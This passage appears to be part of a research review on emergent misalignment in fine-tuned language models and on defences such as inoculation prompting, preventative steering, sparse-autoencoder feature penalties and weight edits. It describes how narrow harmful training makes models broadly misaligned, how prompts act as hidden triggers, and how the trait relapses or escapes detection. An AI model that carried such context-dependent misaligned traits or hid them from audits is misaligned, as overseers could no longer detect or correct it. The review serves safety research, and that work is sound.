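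An E close to zero is limited evidence for relief, because the malicious prompt alone produces about as much misalignment in the starting model as undefended training does without a prompt. A model that had learned the full trait under this prompt might therefore score no higher than one that had learned nothing. Prompts that don't make the starting model misaligned give a better test, and the malicious-prompt model passed on the few that the researcher tried. Dubiński and colleagues found harmless prompts that trigger misalignment in GPT-4.1 after a similar inoculation, but they used insecure code and a wider range of prompts.

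The malicious-prompt model's projection seems to conflict with its behaviour. The projection returned halfway to the undefended model's, even after allowing for the prompt's effect on the correct-advice model, yet the model showed no more broad misalignment than the starting model. One explanation is that the model learned to give bad medical advice under the prompt, and the direction reflects this narrow behaviour as well as broad misalignment. The direction came from a model trained on the same advice, so it could easily contain both.

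The starting model might also give bad medical advice when told to be malicious, so the return of bad advice needs to be compared with that model's behavior. This concern is much weaker for the neutral-facts model, because its training prompts don't include any request for bad advice. Its score rose from 0.473 to 0.772 when those prompts were restored, so at least in that model, part of the narrow lesson depends on the context.

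All these results come from one model size and one dataset, and they depend on how readily Qwen follows a malicious prompt. If the starting model refused such prompts, the same inoculation prompt could become a new trigger, and its advantage over neutral prompts might shrink or disappear.

### Predicting which prompts bring the trait back

Tan and colleagues had found that a prompt about writing secure code could bring back misalignment, although its wording is nothing like that of the malicious training prompt. Kwon and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of prompt are more alike inside the model than in their wording.

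They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on five narrow datasets of harmful advice, with the malicious system prompt in every example. They then tested each model under 18 system prompts, including requests for bad advice, professional roles such as doctor or lawyer, and ordinary requests to be helpful. For each prompt t, they measured how similar the model's activation was to its average activation on the inoculated training examples:

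similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the activation at the last token before the answer begins, and μ is the average activation at that position over the training examples. The model hasn't started writing the answer at that point, so the answer can't affect h(q, t). The researchers also used different questions to measure similarity and misbehaviour, so shared questions can't explain the match between them.

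They compared this similarity with the rate of misaligned answers under each prompt, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the prompts in the same order. As a baseline, they had a separate language model score how close each prompt's text was in meaning to the training prompt.

| Behaviour and model | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
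| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The capitals experiment inoculated models against writing in capital letters while they learned to answer in another language. Some test prompts asked for a style that suggests capitals without mentioning them, such as a town crier's announcement, and others asked the model not to use capitals. Text similarity fails here because "do not write in uppercase" is about the same thing as the training prompt but asks for the opposite. A second version of the activation measure, which compared each test prompt with the training prompt on the same question, gave similar results.

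The correlations for activation similarity are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers measured similarity at every layer and reported the layer with the highest correlation. For misalignment, this was layer 16 in the smaller model and layer 32 in the larger one. With dozens of layers and only 18 prompts, the best layer will look good partly by chance. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and scoring it on another would reduce this problem. One figure caption mentions held-out prompts, but the description of the method doesn't mention such a split. Picking the best layer can't easily explain a gap as large as the one for capitals. The gap for misalignment is smaller, so a test with the layer fixed in advance would be useful.

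Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation and did not show that the similar activations bring the trait back. A prompt that asks for bad behaviour may produce activations like those of the malicious training prompt and also make any model misbehave. The correlations use each prompt's total rate of misaligned answers rather than the excess over the starting model's rate, so they may partly measure how malicious the prompts are. Using the excess, E, would remove much of this problem. A causal test could keep a harmless prompt, shift the model's activations towards the training average, and check whether the misaligned answers return.

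### Whether steering leaves fewer triggers

Preventative steering might leave fewer triggers than an inoculation prompt because it adds no sentence that a user could later type. Samyani's comparison of the two defences supports this in most settings. Restoring the inoculation prompt brought back less of the unwanted language in steered models than in inoculated ones, and the same was true of sycophancy in a small Gemma model. Qwen3-32B, trained on obviously wrong trivia answers, also showed less conditional misalignment after steering than after inoculation. On reward hacks, the two defences were about equal, and the inoculated model was less misaligned under its training prompt than the undefended model.

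This comparison favours steering because only the inoculated models were trained with the prompt. The equivalent test for a steered model is to restore its vector. Samyani did this in the trivia experiment and again found less misalignment in the steered model than in the inoculated model under its prompt. But the vector produced little misalignment even in the undefended model, so the test was unlikely to reveal a conditional trait. The forum study had a related problem measuring how much of the misalignment direction each model needed before it misbehaved, because the answers became incoherent before the inoculated models reached 50% misalignment.

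The results on misalignment also rely on the eight standard questions that the commenter on Samyani's post criticised. Sampling more answers to each question doesn't help, because the result still depends on the choice of questions. Undefended training produced only 2.6% misaligned answers in the trivia experiment and even fewer in the one on reward hacks, so one unusual question could account for much of either figure. The eight questions can also mislead by missing misalignment. In the forum study, the neutral-facts model without a prompt gave 0.4% misaligned answers on these questions but 14.3% on the wider set of 41. The same objection applies to Kwon's results and most of Dubiński's, which use the same eight questions or close variants.

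Samyani's results on language and sycophancy don't depend on those questions, so they are better evidence that steering leaves a weaker link to a particular prompt, but they don't show that steered models have no triggers. The commenter asked whether the tests had looked for unexpected triggers or only for requests for the unwanted trait. The system-prompt test by Grant and colleagues suggests that a steered model may also respond to features of the training context that no one intended as a cue. A steered model looked almost harmless under a different system prompt, but restoring the original one brought back most of the malice.

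## Which features change

A projection measures how far a model's activations have moved along a direction researchers chose beforehand. If harmful training made a model more sarcastic and less willing to refuse, a projection on the malice direction might capture part of each change or miss both. A sparse autoencoder lets researchers check many thousands of directions at once without deciding in advance which trait to look for.

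### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations at one layer from a few parts. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature activations zₖ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then adds up one direction dₖ for each active feature, plus a constant b:

h ≈ b + Σₖ zₖdₖ

Public autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have about 131,000 features, of which about 64 are active at a typical token. Researchers work out what a feature means only after the autoencoder is trained, by looking at the passages that activate the feature most strongly. Usually another language model writes a short description.

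To compare two models, researchers run both on the same text, average each feature's activation over all tokens and prompts, and subtract:

Δₖ = mean zₖ(harmful fine-tune) − mean zₖ(reference model)

They rank the features by Δₖ. To test whether the features near the top or bottom affect behaviour, they steer with them by adding αdₖ to the activations.

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) use a variant that first subtracts the two models' average activations and then compares the difference with each feature's direction. This skips the encoder, so a feature can rank highly even if it is rarely active in either model.

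In an invented example, a sarcasm feature activates at 3.6 on one token in four and at zero on the rest, so its average activation is 0.9. The table compares this feature with three others in models trained on harmful or harmless medical advice.

| Feature | Starting model | Harmless fine-tune | Harmful fine-tune | Shift from starting model | Shift from harmless fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
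| Medical terms | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Numbered lists | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Sarcasm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Refusal | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

Ranking features by how much they differ from the starting model puts medical terms first, although training on harmless advice teaches those terms just as well. Comparing with a model fine-tuned on harmless advice instead puts numbered lists first. Steering might then show that adding the list feature only produces more lists, while adding the sarcasm feature makes the model hostile. The ranking narrows the search, but steering is still needed to test what each feature does.

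### What harmful training changes

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this method on versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. The feature that steered the original model most strongly towards misalignment ranked only tenth by shift. In the pre-training data, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real conversations, it was active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules), especially those that tell the assistant to become someone else. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature, and it also predicts whether a fine-tuned model will be misaligned.

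The autoencoder learned its features from the base model, before any harmful fine-tuning. GPT-4o could therefore already represent the toxic persona, and harmful training made the model use it more. That may be why the change is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared the result with a model trained on good advice from the same field. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while those trained on good advice almost never did.

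Only 7% to 27% of the features shifted, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. The researchers read the descriptions of the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose in every model, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell.

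Vetter and colleagues then steered each harmless model with about 30 promising features, and about a fifth of these produced misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, a feature for "evil" or "uncensored" jailbreak personas raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most effective feature raised the rate to only 16%, less than fine-tuning did.

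How far a feature had shifted did not predict how well it steered. The researchers tested 50 random features from each model's most-shifted pool. In the three models with reported averages, steering with these features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features picked by description. Picking features by description was much more useful than ranking them by shift size alone, but it could have missed features that matter but have innocent-looking descriptions.

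### Features that protect against misalignment

Features that become less active during training can matter as much as those that become more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most when GPT-4o learned to give bad advice. The feature with the largest drop is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages, and on web pages it responds to practical, explanatory writing. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers incoherent.

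However, subtracting many of these features from the original model did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment, such as the toxic persona, from features that protect against it. Vetter and colleagues found protective features in smaller models too. Strengthening one of them, a feature for statements about the assistant's role, lowered misalignment in the medical Llama model from 22.9% to 1.7%.

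Preventative steering and inoculation prompting could both leave harmful features at their usual level and still change the protective ones. For example, preventative steering towards hallucination made models refuse far more often in experiments by Tang and colleagues. A rise in refusal features is one possible cause, and a projection onto the hallucination vector might not reveal it.

### Where the features come from

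Vetter and colleagues also searched one million web documents for the text that most activates the features behind misalignment. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and control, and a lot of mocking political commentary. Fine-tuning on this human-written text did not make the models coherently misaligned, even after another model had cleaned it up into question-and-answer pairs. Fine-tuning on new pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes did make them coherently misaligned, with up to 10.8% of answers misaligned.

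One proposed interpretation is that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant role rather than creating a new one. If so, an inoculation prompt might work by attaching that character to the prompt instead, which would be a form of conditioning. The experiment doesn't test this, and it doesn't show whether the format or the style of machine-written text made the difference.

### Ranking features by their effect

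Since the size of a shift says little about a feature's effect, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, rank features another way. They take a single misaligned model and collect misaligned and ordinary answers to the same prompts. For each answer, they estimate how much a feature contributed to it:

δₖ = −(g · dₖ)((h − h̄) · dₖ)

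Here g is the activation gradient for that answer, and h̄ is the average activation over many prompts. The first factor shows whether moving along the feature's direction would make the answer more likely, and the second shows whether the activation is already unusually far in that direction. If the gradient along dₖ is −0.2 and the activation is 3 units beyond its average, δₖ is 0.6. A feature with a stronger gradient of −0.5 scores zero if its activation is average, because it could have produced the answer but didn't contribute to it.

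Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged δₖ over the prompt and subtracted the value for ordinary answers from the value for misaligned ones. More of the top 100 features by this measure could steer the model than of the top 100 by shift. The same feature ranked first for emergent misalignment and for a model that validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They call it the "provocative" feature because it responds to heated political argument. Two traits that look unrelated can therefore share an internal cause, which complicates defending against one trait at a time.

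### Penalising features during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment by stopping chosen features from changing. They compared a misaligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its starting model and steered with the features that had shifted most. They looked for features that could both cause misalignment in the starting model and reduce it in the misaligned one, and kept 20 at layer 20. They then fine-tuned the starting model again with a penalty added to the loss:

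L_total = L + λ · mean[Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ max(0, zⱼ⁰ − zⱼ)²]

The first sum covers features k that harmful training raises, and the second covers features j that it lowers. The reference values z⁰ come from a frozen copy of the starting model run on the same tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, a harmful feature with an activation of 0.9 and a reference value of 0.1 adds 0.8² = 0.64 to the first sum, but it adds nothing if its activation falls below 0.1.

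After one pass of training on bad financial advice without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 40% of the time. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% and a very strong one to 2.8%, but the very strong penalty also made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 avoided most of that incoherence. Across six kinds of training data, including bad legal advice and insecure code, penalizing the same 20 features reduced misalignment by an average of 93% at one setting, while the models' success at their narrow task fell by only about 4%.

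In Nadaf's experiment, by contrast, removing a whole subspace of activations also prevented the narrow bad advice. A model can evidently keep giving bad advice in one field without the broad change, at least for a while. Penalising random features had no such benefit, and penalising the features with the largest shifts worked only partly.

But misalignment returned when training continued for more passes, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the cause in several ways:

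- They froze the layers after layer 20, in case these had learned to work around the penalty. Misalignment still returned.
- They replaced the layer-20 activation at each generated token with the starting model's. This eliminated misalignment, so the cause lay at layer 20 or earlier.
- They searched the relapsed model for features again and found new ones at layer 20 that could steer it. Penalising both the old and the new features kept misalignment lower during long training.

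The model therefore seems to have learned the trait through features outside the original 20. They think it less likely that the old features changed meaning, because the autoencoder still rebuilt the activations well. That is fairly weak evidence, since an autoencoder can rebuild an activation accurately even if the model now uses the same direction for something else. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of repurposing during fine-tuning.

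Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their method gave a better balance between safety and narrow learning than either inoculation prompting or preventative steering, but they compared the methods by behaviour, not by which features had changed. Their relapsed models suggest that a defended model could look normal on every feature known to cause misalignment and still have learned the trait through others. To compare features, researchers would therefore need to search each defended model afresh.

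### Using features to read the training data

Researchers can also use features to predict, before training, what a model is likely to learn from a dataset. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Dolci, an open dataset of paired answers in which one answer is marked as preferred. They grouped features that tend to be active together and measured which groups were more active in the preferred answers. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and checked which groups had changed in its own answers.

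The predictions for the dataset as a whole matched the changes closely (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because many of these prompts make up only about 0.1% of the data. The method also revealed that some preferred answers in Dolci comply with unsafe requests. The trained model did worse on tests of harmful compliance.

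A feature can then serve as a correction to the training signal. If r is the reward for an answer and s measures how strongly the answer shows an unwanted feature, training can use

r′ = r − λs

so that the model gains nothing from the feature itself. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one habit of formatting, such as bold text, most methods also reduced others, such as tables and emoji. Corrections based on autoencoder features spread less to other habits, but were also weaker overall, perhaps because the autoencoder splits a habit like bold text into several narrow features.

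One of their experiments comes close to showing how steering during training changes a model's internal directions. To strengthen refusal, they steered models with a refusal vector on the preferred answers. After training, the same vector had less effect on refusal than it had on models trained in other ways. Recomputing the vector from the trained model recovered only some of the lost effect, so a rotated direction can explain only part of the loss. Later layers may also have learned to respond less to the vector. The direction stayed more usable when they steered on the rejected answers instead, where the vector accounted for the refusals. The effect of training with a vector therefore depends on whether the vector fits the data or works against it, much as relief and counter-push would suggest.

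A forum study of selective inoculation used features to write the inoculation prompt. In its datasets, every answer had a harmless trait, such as capital letters, and half also had a harmful one, such as malice. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read both its own answers and the training answers, and the study selected the 200 features that were most elevated in the training answers. Another model removed the features that the harmless trait or ordinary formatting could explain, and wrote a prompt from the rest. The study added this prompt only to examples where at least three of the ten most unusual features were suspicious.

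This method suppressed the harmful trait about as well as a hand-written prompt did, without anyone specifying the trait. In some cases it failed to stop related traits that the data did not show directly, such as sycophancy when the training data showed malice. The largest feature differences may reflect only the most obvious trait in the data. The study used one training run per condition, so small differences between its methods are uncertain.

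### The missing comparison

None of this research compares the features of a steered or inoculated model with those of an undefended one. Tan and colleagues left a closer study of inoculated models to future work, and later studies of such models' internals examined whole activations or single directions. It is not yet known whether the two defences leave the toxic persona and similar features unchanged, suppress them or tie them to a context.

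Much of the material for comparing features across these models already exists. Grant and colleagues trained steered, inoculated and undefended versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same data, LoRA settings and optimiser, and public autoencoders are available for that model. A good comparison would also include a model trained on harmless answers and models trained with a random vector or neutral prompts. Every model, including the starting model, would read the same text once without the cue and once with it.

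The three explanations predict different results. If either relief or a conditional trait is the right explanation, harmful features should stay near their level in the harmless model when the cue is absent. With the cue, they should be no more active than in the starting model if relief is right, but more active if the model has learned a conditional trait. Counter-push is harder to detect because a feature's activation can't fall below zero, so a harmful feature that was already inactive would look the same however strongly training had changed the weights to suppress it. Researchers would have to look for protective features that had become more active, or for harmful features that respond less to the cue than in the starting model.

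The choice of layer also matters, because Vetter and colleagues analysed layers 11 and 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Grant and colleagues add their vector at layer 20. An autoencoder at layer 15 could show only part of how the weights adapted to the vector, and nothing of what later layers learned. The comparison would need autoencoders on both sides of layer 20, and a check that they still reconstruct the activations of a model whose weights have learned to offset a vector.

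A dictionary from the starting model may also lack features that form during training. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features from both models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an alternative that learns features from the difference between the two models' activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, also found features for a toxic persona and for refusal in misaligned models. The main findings therefore don't depend on a single kind of dictionary.

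### How training affects what researchers can find

Even in a careful comparison, a trait that is hard to find could appear to be absent. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks from the models' activations with four techniques, including steering and a model trained to describe activations in words.

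Szablewski and colleagues trained quirks into models, such as a fondness for submarines, and found that how easily they could detect a quirk varied greatly with the training method, even between models that behaved alike. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed the relevant examples into the model's original preference training instead of adding a separate round of narrow fine-tuning. They were harder still to find in most models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The models had only about a billion parameters, and a narrow quirk may be harder to see in features than a broad change of character.

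Nearly all the feature studies above used separate rounds of narrow fine-tuning, where changes in features are often easier to detect. Anthropic uses inoculation prompting within the much broader training of its production models, where the same features could be fainter. The defences also change the training method, so a smaller shift in harmful features in an inoculated model than in an undefended one could have two explanations. The model might have learned less of the trait, or it might have stored the trait in a form that the autoencoder captures poorly. Researchers could check by training an undefended model only until it shows the trait about as often as the defended one, then comparing the two models' features.

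## What changes in the weights

Training changes a model's activations only by changing its weights. If researchers could find the part of the weights that stores a trait, they could check whether a defended model had learned the trait without guessing which prompt brings it out. They might also be able to delete the trait. So far, finding where a trait is stored in the weights has been difficult, even for traits whose directions are easy to find in the activations.

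### From a weight update to an activation shift

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. Training changes W by ΔW. It also changes earlier layers, which shifts the input by Δx. The layer's contribution then changes by

(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = ΔW x + W Δx + ΔW Δx

The term ΔW x comes directly from the change in the layer's weights. The term W Δx comes from applying the layer's original weights to a changed input, so activations can move along a trait direction even at a layer whose weights haven't changed.

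For example, suppose each activation has two numbers and the trait direction is (1, 0). Training makes an early layer add (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the trait direction. A later layer, which training doesn't change, responds to (0, 1) by adding (1, 0). The activation has moved by (1, 1), so its projection on the trait direction has risen by 1. But the weight update only writes (0, 1), so it has no component along the trait direction to delete.

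To find the weights that control the projection h · u, researchers can take its gradient with respect to all the weights θ:

∇(h · u) = Jᵀu

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the activation h with respect to θ. The calculation takes one backward pass per prompt and would pick out the early layer in the example. Nadaf instead looked for the trait directions in the outputs of the weight matrices. The next few results depend on this shortcut.

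### Blocking the trait directions in the update

Keeping the reckless-speaker directions out of the activations during training had completely prevented broad misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf then tried keeping the same directions out of the weight updates. This experiment trained a LoRA on only two matrices per layer, the ones that write the output of the attention and feed-forward parts into the residual stream. In a LoRA update BA, the columns of B set the directions that the update can write. At every step, Nadaf therefore replaced the gradient of B with

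∇B′ = (I − UUᵀ)∇B

where the columns of U are the reckless-speaker directions from three layers, up to twelve in total.

Filtering out the part of the gradient along the reckless-speaker directions had almost no effect. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time with the filter and 26.7% without it, and it learned the narrow harmful advice about equally well (81.9% and 80.1%). Nadaf also tried the opposite filter, which kept only the part of the gradient along these directions. Misalignment fell to 11.5% and the narrow advice to 50.7%. Updates confined to these directions can therefore teach some of the trait, but a model learns it just as well through other directions when these are blocked.

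As the two-number example suggests, the new weights can write along other directions, which the model's original weights then convert into the reckless-speaker directions. Removing those directions from the activations prevents this too, because it deletes them regardless of which weights produced them. The comparison isn't exact, since the activation experiment trained seven kinds of matrix per layer instead of two.

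### Editing finished weights

Nadaf also tried three edits to finished weights. Each edit stopped certain matrices from writing along chosen directions. Nadaf applied only one of them to models that were already misaligned, and applied the other two to the original Qwen model to see whether they made misaligned answers less likely or harder to induce.

Nadaf used three misaligned models from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained on bad medical, financial and extreme sports advice. He removed the part of each weight update that lay along the reckless-speaker directions, which was only 0.3% of the total weight change. If that figure is a share of the squared size, twelve random directions out of 5,120 would account for about 0.23%, so the update is barely concentrated in these directions. Removing this part did not selectively reduce broad misalignment. Where the removal had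 a clear effect, it reduced the narrow behaviour more than the broad one.

In the original model, Nadaf looked for a direction that represents being a misaligned assistant but not the ability to write a bad character in a story. Removing it lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.23 nats and for writing bad characters by 0.46 nats. The difference was well within the uncertainty, so the edit showed no sign of removing misalignment while preserving the ability to write bad characters. The test was weak, though, and could have missed a useful effect.

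### Testing for removal with a dose

The remaining edit came with a test meant to show whether it removed the trait or only suppressed it. The test is to add the trait direction to the edited model's activations and find the smallest amount that makes the model misaligned. If the edit removed what the trait depends on, the model should need a larger amount than it did before the edit, or respond less to each increase. If the edit only suppressed the trait, the original amount should still make the model misaligned.

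Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker directions from the outputs of six matrices in the original model, two at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. The dose rose from 0 to 0.30 of the typical activation length at each layer, in steps of 0.075. Nadaf measured the margin between misaligned and aligned answers on 75 questions. The onset is the smallest dose that raised the average margin by more than 4 nats.

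| Model | Direction added | Onset | Rise in margin per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Reckless speaker | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited | Reckless speaker | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited | Reckless speaker, extracted again after the edit | 0.15 | 76.1 |
| Edited | Random | Not reached | 1.1 |

The edited model needed the same dose as the original and responded slightly more to each increase. The trait might have moved to a new direction, making the old one a poor test, so Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model. About 97% of what the second extraction found lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared.

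No training took place after the edit, so the directions that Nadaf describes as having re-formed were not relearned. The edit changed six matrices, and all the other layers could still write along those directions. The unchanged dose is also unsurprising, because Nadaf added the vector directly to the residual stream after the edited matrices and did not alter how later layers respond to it. The test does show that this edit removed very little, but it would be more informative for an edit that could have changed the later layers' response.

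Nadaf also gave the edited model an inoculation-style prompt without adding any vector. The margin rose, passing the onset threshold according to the main text but not according to the appendix. Without the original model's margin under the same prompt for comparison, neither result would show that the edit had hidden a trait behind a trigger.

The dose test could be more useful for models trained with a defence. Relief predicts that a defended model needs about the same dose as the starting model, while counter-push predicts a larger dose because the added vector first has to overcome the resistance in the weights. If the trait is conditional, the model might need a smaller dose when the training prompt is restored. A similar attempt in the forum study of inoculated models failed because the answers were incoherent.

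In all three edits, Nadaf looked for trait directions in the output of the weight matrices, so the failures are closer to one result than to three. Nadaf did not edit the weights that the gradient Jᵀu would identify, or the directions along which misaligned models' weights change most. Nadaf also measured only log-probabilities and did not test what the edited models would write. The failures show that one way of finding a trait in the weights doesn't work, but another might.

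### Where fine-tuning writes

In another experiment, Nadaf started from the weights instead of the activations. For each of the three released models, Nadaf found the main directions that its weight update writes along in the middle layers, then combined the three sets into eight shared directions. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen on reckless financial advice, these eight directions held 17.1% of the squared size of the LoRA's B matrices, about a hundred times the roughly 0.16% that eight random directions would hold.

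Some of this overlap may reflect the subject and format of the answers rather than misalignment, because all three released models had learned to give advice, one of them on finance. Comparing them with a model fine-tuned on good financial advice would show how much of the overlap is harmless, but Nadaf did not include this comparison.

Nadaf then repeated the fine-tuning with a filter that removed the shared directions from the gradient of B. These directions' share of the B matrices fell from 17.1% to 0.08%, but the filter had only a modest effect on behaviour.

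| Training | Misaligned answers | Margin for misaligned answers | Margin for writing bad characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 22.6% | −34.61 | 9.31 |
| Shared directions blocked | 20.9% | −35.15 | 3.50 |
| Random directions blocked | Not scored | −34.76 | 9.56 |

Blocking the shared directions lowered the margin for misaligned answers by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for random directions. This effect is small, and the evidence for it is borderline (p = 0.033 if every test item counts separately, and 0.052 if items with the same question count as one). Blocking the shared directions also made the model much less inclined to write villains' dialogue or explain malware when asked. Nadaf had decided in advance that the reduction in misalignment should be larger than this side effect, but it was far smaller.

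The two margins are also hard to distinguish because both measure how readily the model produces a bad author's words. The filter may have made such words less likely everywhere. Nadaf trained one model per condition and used the filter only at full strength. Testing a weaker filter might show whether misalignment can fall without the model losing its ability to write bad characters.

Researchers can't identify a misaligned model by checking how closely its finished weight update follows the gradient of the misalignment margin in the starting model. For the three misaligned models, the cosine between the two was only 0.003 to 0.004, compared with about 0.024 for a first training step on harmless conversation. The gradient describes small changes near the starting weights, and a full training run goes well beyond them.

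### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Nadaf fine-tuned all the models with LoRA. Unlike a full fine-tuning update, a LoRA update of rank r can depend on only r features of its input and change the output along only r directions.

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether this matters for emergent misalignment. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using either full fine-tuning or a LoRA of rank 32. As a control, they trained other models on secure code written for the same requests. Each model was trained on its data once, in the same format and for the same number of steps. They then asked each model eight questions unrelated to code and measured the share of all answers that were both misaligned and coherent.

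They also measured how much of each weight update's squared size lay along the misalignment direction in five late layers, and divided the result by the amount expected for a random direction. A value of 1 means the update lies along the misalignment direction no more than chance would predict. The table pools four training runs per condition.

| Model and method | Misaligned answers | Difference from secure code (percentage points) | Weights along the direction, insecure code | Weights along the direction, secure code |
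|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, LoRA | 3.41% | +3.31 | 3.68 | 1.71 |
| Instruction-tuned, full | 0.34% | +0.16 | 1.43 | 1.45 |
| Base, LoRA | 1.84% | +1.41 | 3.15 | 1.37 |
| Base, full | 0.06% | −0.03 | 1.32 | 1.28 |

LoRA training made the models broadly misaligned, but full fine-tuning on the same data hardly did. Only LoRA training on insecure code clearly favoured the misalignment direction in the weights. That direction's share of the update was 3.68 times that of a random direction, but this is still only about 0.07% of the update, because a random direction accounts for about 1 part in 5,120. This agrees with Nadaf's finding that trait directions barely stand out in the weights.

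The weight measurement also depends on the choice of direction. Drake and Eberstadt took theirs from LoRA models that were already misaligned from training on insecure code. When they repeated the measurement with a persona vector built from the original model, all the values were between 1.04 and 1.49, and the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning disappeared. The activation results similarly depend on the texts used. On one set, LoRA moved the instruction-tuned model's activations towards the misalignment direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away. On an independent set, both moved them away, though full fine-tuning moved them further.

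The difference in behaviour is better supported. Across five training runs of the instruction-tuned model, LoRA produced misalignment in four, while full fine-tuning never produced more than 0.75% misaligned answers. The main experiments used different learning rates and training software for the two methods, so Drake and Eberstadt also ran both methods with the same settings. LoRA still gave 3.50% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning 0.12%. Full fine-tuning ended with a higher training loss than LoRA. A lower learning rate made the losses match, and full fine-tuning still produced little misalignment. It had a small effect at one learning rate, with 7 misaligned answers out of 800 compared with 1 for secure code.

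### Rank and the kind of data

Among the LoRA models, misalignment fell as rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Higher-rank models answered more of the questions with code, which can't count as misaligned prose, but misalignment also fell among coherent prose answers, from 15.8% to 3.1%. Each rank had only one training run. The rank-64 models also fitted the data more closely, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to rank and amount of training together. In the 7B and 14B models, misalignment was about 2% or less at every rank.

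The trend in the 32B model fits their view that a small LoRA uses the misalignment direction as a shortcut, which a model with enough capacity doesn't need. That view would also explain why they found no early burst of misalignment during full fine-tuning, even while the model was learning to write insecure code. They also tested whether full fine-tuning avoids misalignment just because its updates are larger. Penalising the size of the update left misalignment at or below 1.12%, so larger updates alone don't seem to be the reason.

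Full fine-tuning does not always prevent misalignment. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 22.1% of the instruction-tuned model's answers were misaligned, close to the 25.1% with LoRA. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also reports emergent misalignment with both full fine-tuning and rank-1 LoRA, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Drake and Eberstadt propose that openly harmful advice is already close to broad misalignment inside the model, but they could not measure this closeness well. Their best substitute was how strongly the loss responds to the misalignment direction after training. This measure ranked four datasets in the right order, but four are too few to establish a rule.

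### What may not carry over to other kinds of training

Most studies of what happens inside steered and inoculated models use LoRA on small Qwen models. Grant and colleagues use LoRA in all their fine-tuning runs, mainly on a 7B model, and the forum study of inoculated models uses a rank-1 LoRA on a 14B model. A larger model with all its weights trained might respond to the same vector or prompt by changing different weights, or by learning the task without the trait.

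The risk seems greatest for data like insecure code, where the choice of fine-tuning method decided whether the trait appeared. Drake and Eberstadt tested inoculation on these data only with LoRA. Presenting the code as a requested security exercise lowered misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero, and two more runs gave the same result. The insecure share of the coherent code the model wrote also fell, from 27.8% to 9.7%. The same test would reveal little about inoculation under full fine-tuning, because there is almost no misalignment to prevent.

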